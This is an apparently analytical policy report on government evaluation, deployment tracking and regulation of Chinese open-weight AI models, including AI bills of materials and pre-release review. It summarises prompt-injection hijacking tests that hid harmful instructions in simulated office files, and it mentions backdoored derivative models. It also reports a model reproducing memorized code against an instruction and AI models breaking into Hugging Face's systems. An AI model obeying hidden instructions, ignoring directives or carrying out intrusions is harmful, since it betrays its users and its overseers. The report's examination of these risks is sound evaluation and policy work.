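CAISI built a simulated office with invented emails, calendar events and documents, and hid instructions to carry out harmful tasks in them. It tested four tasks and three hiding places. For each model and each pairing of task and hiding place, it used the most effective of 31 public attacks. None of these attacks worked on GLM-5.2, whereas DeepSeek's models did badly in CAISI's 2025 hijacking tests.

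A determined attacker would write new instructions for a particular model, so CAISI also used an automated system that repeatedly created and improved attacks. GLM-5.2 withstood these attacks longer than the other open models but not as long as the closed American ones. This comparison covered only one harmful task and one place to hide the instructions, with five runs, so it is weaker evidence than the test with public attacks.

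For a company choosing a model, the hijacking result may be more useful than the exploit score. A high exploit score indicates a risk from attackers to everyone, whether or not they use the model. Hijacking is mainly a risk to the model's users, who can reduce it by choosing a model that is harder to hijack or by giving the agent access to fewer files.

### What the scores can miss

Weak prompting can make a model look less capable than it is. When CAISI left out a prompt that Zhipu recommends for mathematics, GLM-5.2's scores fell by 5 to 10 percent. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Attackers can spend weeks finding the prompts and tools that suit one model.

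Further training can change the result much more. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2. According to Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the two models have the same base, and all the new model's gains came from later training. CAISI's July report fairly described GLM-5.2 as released, but it was a poor guide to what that base could do by the end of August. Other groups can also train open weights further, although few have Zhipu's money and experience.

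Memorized code can raise a model's scores. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model had apparently seen much of the original code in training, and it could compare the altered version with what it remembered. Pogorelec reports that remembered code contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. In another test, Irregular told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so.

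Closed models also memorize code, so memorization doesn't necessarily distort a comparison between open and closed models. But it makes a high score weaker evidence that a model can find flaws in unfamiliar code, such as a hospital's private software. Cutting off the internet during a test doesn't help, because the memorized code is already in the weights. CAISI could reduce the problem by using more private tests like PortBench, but outsiders can't check those as easily.

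The same model can score differently on the same test. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's July report and 24.4 percent in the joint report two weeks later. The difference is more than three times the margin of error CAISI gave for the first score, so a change in the setup is a more likely cause than chance. A gap of two or three points between models in different reports therefore means little. The gap between K3 and the leading American models was much larger, at 44 points, and those scores came from a single report.

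### How fast are the tests, and what do agencies do with them?

An assessment is most useful before the weights are public, because the developer can still delay or change the release. The table shows the number of days from each model's release to the publication of its assessment. The figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro is an upper limit, since the model came out sometime in April.

| Model | Release | Weights public | Assessment published | Days after release | Days after weights |
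|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | August 2025 | September 30, 2025 | About 40 | About 40 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 6, 2025 | November 6, 2025 | December 12, 2025 | 36 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | April 2026 | May 1, 2026 | 30 at most | 30 at most |
| GLM-5.2 | June 16, 2026 | June 16, 2026 | July 17, 2026 | 31 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | Planned by July 27 | July 23, 2026 | 7 | 4 days before the planned date |
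| GLM-5.3 | August 14, 2026 | August 28, 2026 | September 17, 2026 | 34 | 20 |

CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, after 22 days, and published the summary on July 17 (CAISI, 2026). Axios had reported on June 25 that two private security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, had already evaluated the model. Their tests gave defenders an early warning, while CAISI's report included a wider range of tests and compared GLM-5.2 with versions of American models that the public can't use.

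Kimi K3 is the only model in the table whose assessment came before its weights were released, but the agencies had to work quickly and could run only a few tests. Moonshot then published the weights as planned, and K3's results were hardly alarming enough to make a strong case for waiting. GLM-5.3 would have been a better candidate for an early test. Zhipu had warned about the model's hacking ability and waited two weeks before releasing the weights, but CAISI published its report 20 days after the release.

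NIST issued a warning after its 2025 DeepSeek evaluation, but no US agency appears to have responded to the assessments of Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 by announcing measures aimed at those models. The GLM-5.3 assessment had the most visible effect, when two House committees used it in their November report on Chinese models. The NSA may have designated one or more of these models as covered frontier models, but its testing process is classified.

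Some agencies have found more general uses for the testing. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI helps the General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing agency, evaluate AI before federal agencies buy it. A poor hijacking score could count against a model in those evaluations, although the agreement is not specific to open models. In Britain, AISI used its results to support the National Cyber Security Centre's advice that organizations improve their basic security and use AI to defend themselves.

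NIST is also asking for comments until February 22, 2027, on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", which is how much an AI system helps a person do something harmful. Kimi K3 attacked the practice network by itself, whereas an uplift test would give K3 to people with little hacking experience and measure how much further they got than a similar group without it.

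## Can anyone track where open models are running?

Nobody has a reliable count of where open models run in the United States. A company can download a model for free, run it on its own servers and sell a product built on it without telling anyone. Download counts and similar figures show that Chinese open models are popular, but not which companies depend on them. In November 2026, the chairmen of two House committees called for an "AI bill of materials", a standard list of the models inside a product. If an agency warned about a model, buyers could use these lists to find affected products, but only if every company in the supply chain had filled them in honestly.

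### Why so little use is visible

A downloaded model sends nothing back to its developer and can run without an internet connection. IANS reports that one Chinese military project called for models from four developers to run on a network with no outside connection. An American hospital could run models this way to protect patients' records, and outsiders couldn't tell.

Model names don't help much with tracking, because anyone who modifies a model can rename it. In the foreword to their report, the chairmen write that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products". They compare this with the equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE that Congress funded a $5 billion program to remove from American phone networks. Removing that equipment was slow and expensive, but an inspector could find a radio on a cell tower. The House Homeland Security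 Committee considers derivative models far harder to trace.

Customers rarely learn which model they are using. Airbnb's assistant uses a model from Alibaba, but guests see only Airbnb's name. Sometimes the company selling a product doesn't know either, because it bought the AI component from a contractor who built it on someone else's modified version of a model.

### What outsiders can measure

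| Source | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Download counts | How often people fetch a model's files from a hosting site | Copies passed around privately, and whether anyone uses the files |
| Cloud hosts' records | Which customers use a model from the host's catalog | Models that customers install themselves on rented machines |
| Routing services | How much work each model does for the service's customers | Companies that run a model themselves or go straight to a host |
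| Procurement records | Models that a government buyer names in a tender or contract | Free downloads, and models inside products with other names |
| Network scans | Model servers that anyone on the internet can reach | Servers behind a firewall |

Download counts are the easiest figures to get, but they are easily misread. According to Bot Mutiny, the chairmen report that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on the leading site for open models over the previous year. That site is presumably Hugging Face, which is used worldwide, so the share among American companies could be higher or lower. Download counts are also a poor measure of how much a model is used. Some automated systems fetch a model every time they start, so one small team can generate thousands of downloads. Airbnb's assistant, by contrast, handles roughly 29 million exchanges a year at its current rate, and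 the company could have downloaded the underlying model just once.

Routing services come closer to measuring use. One of them, OpenRouter, lets programmers send requests to many models through one account and publishes rankings of how much text each model processes. Telecomlive's *China’s open-source dominance threatens US AI lead, US advisory body warns* reports that models from the Chinese companies Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax dominate the worldwide rankings on both Hugging Face and OpenRouter. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* concludes that Chinese models seem to have caught up with or passed their rivals in adoption. But OpenRouter's customers are mostly programmers who like to switch between models, often to save money, and its figures may leave out large companies with a settled supplier.

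Cloud hosts probably know the most about where open models are running. Airbnb runs its Qwen models through American service providers, and those providers must know which models they run for it. Fireworks AI knew that Anysphere was using Kimi K2.5 before the public did. No general rule appears to require hosts to report this information, and their customers expect them to keep it confidential. A host that only rents out machines may not know what its customers install on them.

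Procurement records are useful for tracking a model when the buyer names it. The House committees found a July tender for a Chinese military cyber training center that required suppliers to integrate DeepSeek. An American contract for a note-taking tool usually names only the tool and its vendor, so a search for "Qwen" would miss a tool built on that model. Free downloads leave no purchase record.

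A network scan can find servers that their owners have left open to the internet. Ollama, a popular program for running open models, normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. If the owner opens it to the internet without adding a password, anyone can request a list of its models. These scans find real security problems, but they mostly find hobbyists and careless companies. They would miss Airbnb if its providers secure their servers. A server can also list a derivative model under a name that hides its origin.

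These sources can't simply be added together, because one copy of Qwen could appear in the download counts, a host's records and a network scan, while another appears in none of them.

### What the House investigation found

The chairmen used the slower method of asking the companies. Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, both Republicans, wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere in April 2026 and added DoorDash in July. Their staff collected documents, written answers and internal evaluations of models, and received briefings from the companies. They also held closed meetings with agencies, AI developers and researchers before publishing their report on November 20.

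Besides its assistant, Airbnb disclosed a second Qwen model, which summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Two days before the chairmen's report came out, the company said its AI work "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models", according to a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Both accounts could be accurate, since Airbnb may use American models far more, but neither includes a total that would show whether it does.

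DoorDash gave the most detailed answer. Its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and the company had put 25 Chinese model families into "non-trivial" use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. DoorDash estimated that it would need up to six months to replace one model built into a larger system, but could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. A count of models would therefore be a poor measure of how much a company depends on them.

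Anysphere's American-branded product contained a Chinese model. The company told the committees that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". It had made no decision and set no timetable (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*). SpaceX had completed its purchase of Cursor in August.

The chairmen's first finding is that Chinese open-weight models are "already widely used across the American economy" but that much of this use is hard to track. The evidence that it is hard to track is strong. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one, so financial records would not have revealed their use of the models. Two congressional committees needed seven months to describe the use at three companies, even though all three cooperated.

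The evidence for "widely used" is weaker. The chairmen call their three cases "illustrative, not exhaustive", and they wrote to Anysphere after its use of Kimi had already become public. Companies picked that way can't show how common the practice is. The download figures suggest that it is common, and so do the reasons for adopting the models. *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) describes a letter to DoorDash in which the chairmen accepted that these models can offer competitive performance, lower costs and more room for customization. In the latest independent ranking they consulted, the highest-ranked American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models. More than a few companies have probably noticed. But nobody has surveyed a random sample of American businesses and published the share that use a Chinese model,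 which is the figure Congress needs most.

### Who would have to report what?

The chairmen made 12 recommendations in five groups, two of which are titled "Know What Is Running" and "Share Threat Information and Strengthen Defenses". The proposals include a standard for recording where models come from, an AI bill of materials, and systematic testing of Chinese models (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

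A committee report has no legal force, so nobody has to follow these recommendations. The government could act on them in several ways, and the table shows who would report to whom under each. The last column is an estimate because the answer would depend on the details.

| Approach | Who would tell whom | Would it need a new law? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standard | Vendors tell buyers who ask | No, NIST could publish one |
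| Condition of federal contracts | Vendors tell the agency that is buying | Probably not, since agencies already set many purchasing terms |
| Notice on company websites | Companies that use Chinese models tell the public | Probably, unless an agency could base a rule on an existing law |
| Duty on all vendors | Vendors tell their customers or a regulator | Almost certainly |
| Voluntary threat sharing | Companies tell CISA and one another; agencies warn companies | No, but companies' legal protection depends on a temporary law |

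Starting with federal contracts would be quickest. Agencies already write their own software security policies, so any of them could ask vendors which models their products contain. A vendor that has prepared the list for one agency could also give it to a hospital with almost no extra work. But if every agency asked for a different format, small vendors would spend a lot of time filling in forms.

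The administration has separately discussed website notices. Three people told Reuters in November that the Treasury Department and the White House science office were considering a rule that would make companies such as Airbnb disclose online that they use Chinese models. The rule was meant to discourage such use without restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule.

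A website notice would disclose that Airbnb uses Qwen, which people already know. It would be less useful in an emergency if it left out the version and the product, because a security team responding to a fault in one release of Qwen would need to know which of its products contained that release. The proposal also covers only Chinese models, so it would not help companies find a faulty American one.

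Sharing threat information works better when companies know which models they run. But attackers have no reason to report their deployments, so a list of deployments can't be used to find them. The House Homeland Security Committee describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. According to public reports cited by the committee, the attacker used a Chinese-made open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Even a complete inventory of the banks' own software would not have included that tool.

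### How an AI bill of materials would work

A software bill of materials lists a program's components so that the owner can check for any component found to have a flaw. An AI bill of materials also lists the models and their history, and often the training data. Two common formats for software bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, already have fields for AI models, so the government would not have to invent a new format.

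The following entry is made up. Larkfield, a small vendor, sells hospitals a tool called ChartBrief that summarizes patients' notes. Larkfield built it on an open model called Heron-8B and runs it with Tarn, the inference program from the earlier example about duplicate bug reports.

| Field | Entry | Could a hospital check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Product | ChartBrief 3.1 | Yes, against its contract |
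| Model file | chartbrief-8b, with its hash | Only if it can get the file |
| Base model | Heron-8B, version 2, from a developer in Hangzhou | Not easily |
| Changes | Merged with Medlark-8B, further trained on clinic notes, then compressed | No |
| Inference software | Tarn 2.3 | Only if it can inspect the server |
| Location | A cloud data center in Ohio | Partly, through its contract |
| Last updated | November 3, 2026 | Yes, against the date of the latest version |

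Suppose CAISI warns that a certain phrase makes version 2 of Heron-8B reveal the records it is processing. The hospital keeps all its vendors' lists in one database, so staff can search for "Heron-8B", find ChartBrief within seconds, and switch it off the same morning. Without the lists, they would have to write to perhaps 200 vendors and wait for replies, and some vendors would have to ask their own suppliers.

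The hospital can connect the product to Heron-8B only because Larkfield recorded the link. The model file's hash would not have been enough, because it no longer matches Heron-8B's after Larkfield's changes. The list would also help with an ordinary software flaw. If Gold Eagle coordinated a patch for Tarn, the hospital could search for "Tarn" and find the same product.

Even after finding ChartBrief, somebody would have to test it for the fault, because Larkfield's training may have removed the behavior or made it harder to trigger. A hospital should probably switch it off in the meantime if doctors can manage without summaries for a few days. If staff can't easily do without a system, keeping it running with closer supervision might be safer.

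### Where the chain breaks

The weakest part of the ChartBrief entry is Medlark-8B, which an anonymous user uploaded to a hosting site without naming its base model. If Medlark is derived from a model with a backdoor, Larkfield has unknowingly brought that model into its product. Larkfield's list, though made in good faith, would be incomplete, and a search for the backdoored model would find nothing.

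Uploaders to Hugging Face can name the base model they started from, but the field is self-reported and optional. An expert who has the weights of both models can sometimes identify a derivative, because further training often leaves most of the weights close to their original values. Heavy retraining makes the comparison harder, and a customer who can reach the model only through a vendor's service cannot make it at all.

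The more companies handle a model, the more likely it is that the base model's name will be lost along the way. Suppose four companies handle a model between its developer and a hospital, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of passing on the name correctly. The hospital would then receive the right name about 41 percent of the time, or about 81 percent of the time if each company's chance were 95 percent. These figures are invented, but for the same reason, a voluntary system that most companies follow could still miss many products.

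Anysphere did not name Composer 2's base model at launch, so a bank whose programmers used Cursor could have kept perfect records and still listed only "Composer 2". Anysphere later named Kimi K2.5 in its technical report, which would have let the bank complete its records. A contract that requires the vendor to name the base model before the sale is more useful to a buyer than a disclosure some weeks later.

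Lists also go out of date. A vendor that runs its product in the cloud can replace the model overnight without customers installing anything. Some products use several models and choose one for each request. A list would have to change whenever the product did, and customers would need notice whenever the base model changed, not just at contract renewal.

### Bans, trade rules and other tools

Officials have considered many ways to limit the use of Chinese models but have adopted few. In July 2026, *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI* (Cooper, 2026) relayed a report that the government wanted to limit companies' use of the models. By November, officials were discussing disclosure instead.

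| Tool | What it would do | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Device bans | Keep DeepSeek off government devices | In force at some federal agencies and in several states |
| Ban on federal use | Keep AI that foreign adversaries control out of the whole government | Proposed in a bill; the chairmen urged a similar ban in November 2026 |
| Guarantees from hosts | Make US hosts of Chinese models vouch for their security and accept liability for breaches | Considered in 2025 |
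| Entity List | Restrict trade with named Chinese developers | No new listing over copying of US models as of October 2026 |
| Supply-chain rules | Block certain products from adversary countries | Considered by the Commerce Department |
| Advisory against use | Discourage companies from choosing Chinese models | Considered by the NSA and the national cyber director's office |
| Bill on US open models | Promote American models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones | Advancing in Congress in early September 2026 |

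A device ban is simple to enforce against an app, because a technician can look for it on a phone, but harder to enforce against a model inside another product. When lawmakers introduced the bill on federal use, SecurityWeek reported that nobody knew how much adversary-controlled AI the government was using. Under the bill, the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of agencies that assesses risks in government purchases, would identify the systems to exclude, with exceptions for research and counterterrorism. Agencies would still need a bill of materials to know which of their products contain those systems.

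The chairmen's version would also cover contractors' work for the government, with a narrow waiver process, and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. The contractor rule could be hard to follow because a company that writes software for the Navy might use Cursor without knowing which model suggested a particular line of code. The chairmen had also asked the Pentagon to list DeepSeek as a Chinese military company, which would restrict the department's contracts with it, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). But contractors can download DeepSeek's weights for free without signing a contract with the company.

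The idea of guarantees from hosts comes from an executive order that the administration considered in 2025, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. The order would have affected the providers that run Qwen for Airbnb. Since no test can rule out a backdoor, a careful host could not honestly guarantee a model's security and would probably stop offering it. Some customers might then move the model to their own servers, where it would be even harder to track.

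The Entity List has a similar weakness, because it mainly restricts what American companies may export to a named firm. Zhipu is already on the list, and CAISI's staff still downloaded its GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, although Axios describes a listing as effectively cutting off American access without a license. A listing may do more to discourage business deals. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that some new licenses for Chinese models require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. An American company's lawyers would be reluctant to negotiate one with a listed firm.

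Treasury Secretary Bessent said in July that the administration could sanction Chinese companies if they had stolen intellectual property through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found no new listings over distillation as of October. Reuters reported in November that officials had stopped short of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies. The Reuters report must refer to the recent dispute over open models and distillation, because Zhipu had been listed earlier.

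The NSA, CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory on September 8. According to Bot Mutiny, the chairmen cite it for the agencies' assessment that six leading Chinese developers copied from American models on an industrial scale. A company deciding whether to use Qwen would need different information, such as which versions the agencies tested and what they found.

The bill on American open models is gentler. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes it as promoting American models and publicizing the risks of Chinese ones. If American developers offered a model as cheap and capable as Qwen, many companies would probably switch without a ban. The chairmen also want an American open-weight initiative, which may change companies' behavior more than their other recommendations, though building good models takes much longer than writing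 a website notice.

### What disclosure and bans would cost

Disclosure rules could burden the people who make derivatives, many of whom are hobbyists or students. Spending ten minutes on a list for each of Hugging Face's 3.27 million public repositories would take about 545,000 hours, and most of those models will never be part of a product. It makes more sense to put the duty on companies that sell products, since they earn money from the models and know their customers. These companies would then have a reason to choose base models with clear records, so uploaders who wanted businesses to use their work would have to document it. Other uploaders would not have to change anything.

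A disclosure rule that embarrasses companies gives them a reason to hide which models they use. If Airbnb posts a notice about Qwen and loses customers, while a competitor hides the same model behind a new name, other companies will hide theirs too. Companies would face less stigma if the lists went only to buyers or covered models from every country. Penalizing false entries would also help, but investigators would need a reliable way to detect them. In the case of Composer 2, an outsider exposed the model by luck.

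Businesses also worry about losing access to cheap models. Dille (2026) reports in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, told lawmakers that open-weight models lower the cost of AI in many industries. Its members have an interest in low costs, but so do their customers. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Smalley that companies and utilities will always ignore security for a lower price. Both could be right, because a company saves money immediately, while its customers may bear much of the cost of a breach.

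A ban would be especially harmful now because Chinese developers make many of the best open models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that there was a "huge overlap" between the best open-source models and the best Chinese ones. DoorDash could replace most of its Chinese models quickly, but its engineers presumably chose them because they were better or cheaper than the alternatives.

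Deciding which models count as Chinese is hard. A rule based on the origin of the base model would restrict Composer 2, which adds American training to Chinese weights. It would allow DeepSeek's version of Llama, which adds Chinese training to American weights, even though CrowdStrike found that this model shared many of R1's problems. An accurate record would have to include who trained the model at each stage and which models' answers they used in training.

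Test results would be a fairer basis for most decisions than a developer's nationality. In Booz Allen's tests of code security, Kimi K2.5 did better than the one American model, so a company that chose by nationality alone could have ended up with less secure code. But tests are least reliable at detecting deliberate sabotage, and they can't measure how much pressure a government might put on a developer. Those are good reasons to consider origin when choosing a model for a power station's control system, though they matter much less for a tool that suggests restaurant descriptions.

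The chairmen's proposals partly reflect this distinction, since the proposed ban covers federal work and high-risk infrastructure but not every business. In July, they had called for "appropriately tailored safeguards" in sensitive uses, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026). A sensible version would require more testing and closer supervision based on a model's origin in most uses, and exclude models on that basis only where a missed backdoor could endanger lives or national security. In both cases, the buyer would need to know what the product contains, so a bill of materials would be useful even if Congress never banned any models.

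## Should open models be reviewed before release?

The US government does not ask developers of open models to submit them for testing before release. Its voluntary testing program covers only closed models, and officials had announced no change by early December 2026. The best argument for a review is that nobody can take weights back once they are public. But if attackers can already download something almost as capable, holding back one more model achieves little. A review therefore makes most sense for the occasional open model that is much more capable than the others.

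### The framework that companies saw in August

On August 4, 2026, White House staff met AI companies to discuss the rules for the testing program that the June order called for. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among the participants. The White House has not published these rules, known as the framework, so the public knows about them only from people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

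According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model that has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. It leaves out open models and adds that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting them after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people who also described the exemption.

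*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) describes the exempt models as those made by American companies. The definition Axios reported would leave Chinese open models out of the program too, although Ramkumar's description could suggest that they are covered. A Chinese developer would also be unlikely to volunteer.

During the review, which can last up to 30 days, the developer has to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access and log who uses it. Officials asked for near-final versions. They did not clearly define "state of the art", but Ramkumar expects the term to cover the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and perhaps not those from Meta or SpaceX.

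The framework is narrower than the order behind it, under which the NSA could still designate an open model.

The exemption is also harder to apply than it sounds, because only the developer has a model's weights before release, so officials have to go by the developer's plans. A company could escape review by promising to publish its weights, although few would give away their best product to avoid a 30-day wait. A more likely problem is a model that starts as a closed service and becomes open later, as Kimi K3 did within about two weeks. An American company that did the same might face a review before launching the service but none before publishing the weights, which can't be undone.

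Officials may still change the exemption. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that they told the industry on August 4 that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. No decision appears to have followed. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On October 13, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models it covers. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

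More recently, the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It is unclear whether a company that publishes its weights counts as a frontier developer for this purpose.

Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from both left and right wants the White House to publish the framework, and that open-source developers mostly did not get to preview it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell that the government might have good reasons to classify the tests, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". This distinction is fair, because an attacker could learn something from the test questions but would gain very little from knowing whether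 open models are exempt.

### Why did the White House exempt them?

The White House has not explained the exemption. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two reasons: anyone can remove the safeguards from open weights, so a safety review would have little effect, and the administration wants American companies to build more open models to compete with China's.

The first reason is weak if the review measures hacking ability, because testers can remove the safeguards themselves and test the model as a serious attacker would have it. They might then advise the developer to delay the release or warn software maintainers. The second reason was probably more important, and it fits what officials have said publicly since the 2025 AI Action Plan.

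Semafor reported in mid-July that Reflection AI and similar companies had recently pitched the administration a new framework for open models, which led to talk of an executive order or other guidance. Semafor gave no details of the proposal. Reflection may have wanted an exemption, a lighter review designed for open models, or government support, which would affect security very differently. No separate order on open models appears to have followed.

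Nvidia is one of the main American developers of open-weight models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Treasury Secretary Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before the August meeting, Mitchell reports. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that Nvidia staff then took part in the meeting, where open models came up. Axios calls Huang an advocate of open source but does not report what he asked for. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models because companies that run these models themselves usually need its chips, and it has agreed to buy Hugging Face. The exemption suited Nvidia, but none of this proves that the company brought it about.

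Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios he thinks the administration is "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. If he is right, the exemption is partly a competition policy. Promoting competition is a legitimate aim, but it leaves open what to do about an American open model that turns out to be unusually good at hacking.

### The case for a check before release

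The government can intervene after a model's release if the developer still controls the model, as it did in June 2026. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before customers could use them again. The models returned on July 1.

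If Anthropic had published the weights, attackers could have kept using the old versions. Testing an open model, debating the results and making any repairs can protect everyone only if they happen before publication.

The government had already begun to work this way with closed models before the framework existed. It worked closely with OpenAI ahead of the release of GPT-5.6 on July 9, and Google gave it early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber later that month, according to Forlini. Supporters of a review for open models can reasonably ask why officials don't check them too, since nobody can switch off an open model the way a company can switch off its closed one.

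A check before release also gives defenders time. If testers found that a new model was very good at attacking one kind of web server, its maintainers could use the model to find and patch flaws before the release. CAISI has usually published its assessments of open models weeks after the weights came out, when attackers had already had the models for as long as defenders.

Developers with good intentions and a close knowledge of their model can still misjudge it, because they don't see classified information about foreign hackers or reports of attacks on other companies. Government testers might notice that a seemingly minor skill would give a particular criminal group an ability it lacks. The testers can also be wrong, so the developer needs to see at least a summary of their evidence and have a chance to reply.

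The Anthropic case can also support the other side. For 19 days, customers who depended on Fable 5 had to find an alternative because of a dispute they had no part in. A hospital or software company that runs an open model on its own servers does not face that risk, because the model cannot be recalled. That is a problem when a model is dangerous, but it also protects ordinary users from a sudden government decision.

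### The case against

The most obvious drawback is delay. Zhipu took 59 days to go from releasing GLM-5.2 to announcing GLM-5.3, so an American developer that waited 30 days to release each version could lose much of its lead over a competitor. The framework's security conditions would also be harder for a small company to meet. OpenAI can limit access to one unreleased model and have people work on another, but at a company with 80 employees, the people who lose access might be the only ones who can fix the model.

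Even a voluntary program also adds legal risk. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if someone raised safety concerns afterwards. A small developer might feel it has to take part because a plaintiff's lawyer could later ask why it didn't. It would then need lawyers to negotiate the confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property terms that Axios expects the framework to include.

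But an exemption may not help these companies. Nolan reports that companies working with open weights are unsure whether they could submit a model for review. Some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". A bank might choose a closed model that the government has tested over an open one that it hasn't, even if the test covered only hacking and didn't assess whether the product was safe to use. Letting open developers submit models voluntarily would address much of this complaint.

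Foreign developers are a harder problem. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen. It relies on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the US government, which matters little to a developer in Beijing. If only American developers wait, companies and attackers can keep downloading Chinese models while they do. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios he had a different worry, that leaving open models out of the framework could itself help Chinese open-source companies. Both concerns are plausible, but they support opposite policies, and neither comes with an estimate of how many customers would switch to Chinese models.

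A review could also reduce outside scrutiny, because independent researchers can't examine a model's weights until the developer publishes them. A 30-day wait would delay their work by a month. The loss would be much greater if a license took a year or if the burden of review led companies not to publish weights at all. The secrecy of the current framework makes this worse, because outsiders couldn't check the reviewers' reasons either.

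Defenders also need models they control. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face reportedly used open models to help with its response. Mitchell reports that Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions by two OpenAI models between July 9 and July 13.

An open model would be useful for such work. The filters on a closed model might block a request to analyze an attacker's commands because it looks like a request for help with an attack. Records of a break-in can also contain passwords and customers' data, which a company may not want to send to anyone else. In this case, the intrusion also came from one of the leading suppliers of closed models.

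But this is a better argument against banning open models than against reviewing new ones. Hugging Face could only have used models that already existed, and a 30-day wait for the next release would not have taken those away. The company also knows more about running open models than almost anyone. Most hospitals would struggle to set one up during an attack, so they would benefit only if a security firm did it for them.

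### What would release add?

NTIA asks about marginal risk, the danger that publishing a model adds when others are already available. This is more useful for a release decision than how dangerous the model is in general, which both sides often argue about. Marginal risk depends mainly on how far the new model is ahead and how soon someone else would publish an equal one.

An invented example shows how these combine. Suppose criminals using the best available open model break into 100 small companies a month. A new model would raise that to 110, and an equally good one from abroad will appear in two months. Holding the new model back for those two months would prevent about 20 break-ins. If the new model would instead raise the number to 160, and nobody would match it for six months, holding it back for those six months would prevent about 360.

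Defenders would use the new model too. If they could prevent 15 break-ins a month with it, withholding the first model would leave companies worse off, with 5 more break-ins each month than if the developer had published it. Withholding the second would still prevent 45 a month, or 270 over the six months. As a rule:

extra harm = (break-ins added per month − break-ins prevented per month) × months until an equal model is public

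Nobody can estimate these numbers precisely. Tests on practice networks don't measure how many real companies criminals will attack, and no one knows what a foreign developer will publish. But the rule does show which facts to look for. A model's test score matters less than the difference between it and the score of the best model already available for download.

How useful it is to review open models before release depends partly on how far they lag behind closed ones. The gap is now roughly four to eight months, so a developer that published a model equal to the best closed ones would give criminals something they couldn't otherwise download for months. If the gap shrank to one month, the same release would give them that ability only about a month early, and reviewing it would do much less good.

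A small gap between closed and open models would still be dangerous, because defenders with early access to closed models would have only a month to find and patch flaws before attackers could download something similar. The marginal risk of each open model would fall while the total risk from AI hacking rose. A policy based only on marginal risk could therefore approve every release during the most dangerous period. The remedy is faster patching, since reviewing any single open model could not reduce the danger much.

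The right baseline for judging an open model is what attackers can do with the tools they can actually get. Filters and account bans limit what criminals can do with closed models, so an open model with the same skills may still help them. But some will get past the filters or use stolen accounts, so the baseline should include some criminal use of closed models. Estimating that use is a job for CISA and the NSA as much as for the people who run tests.

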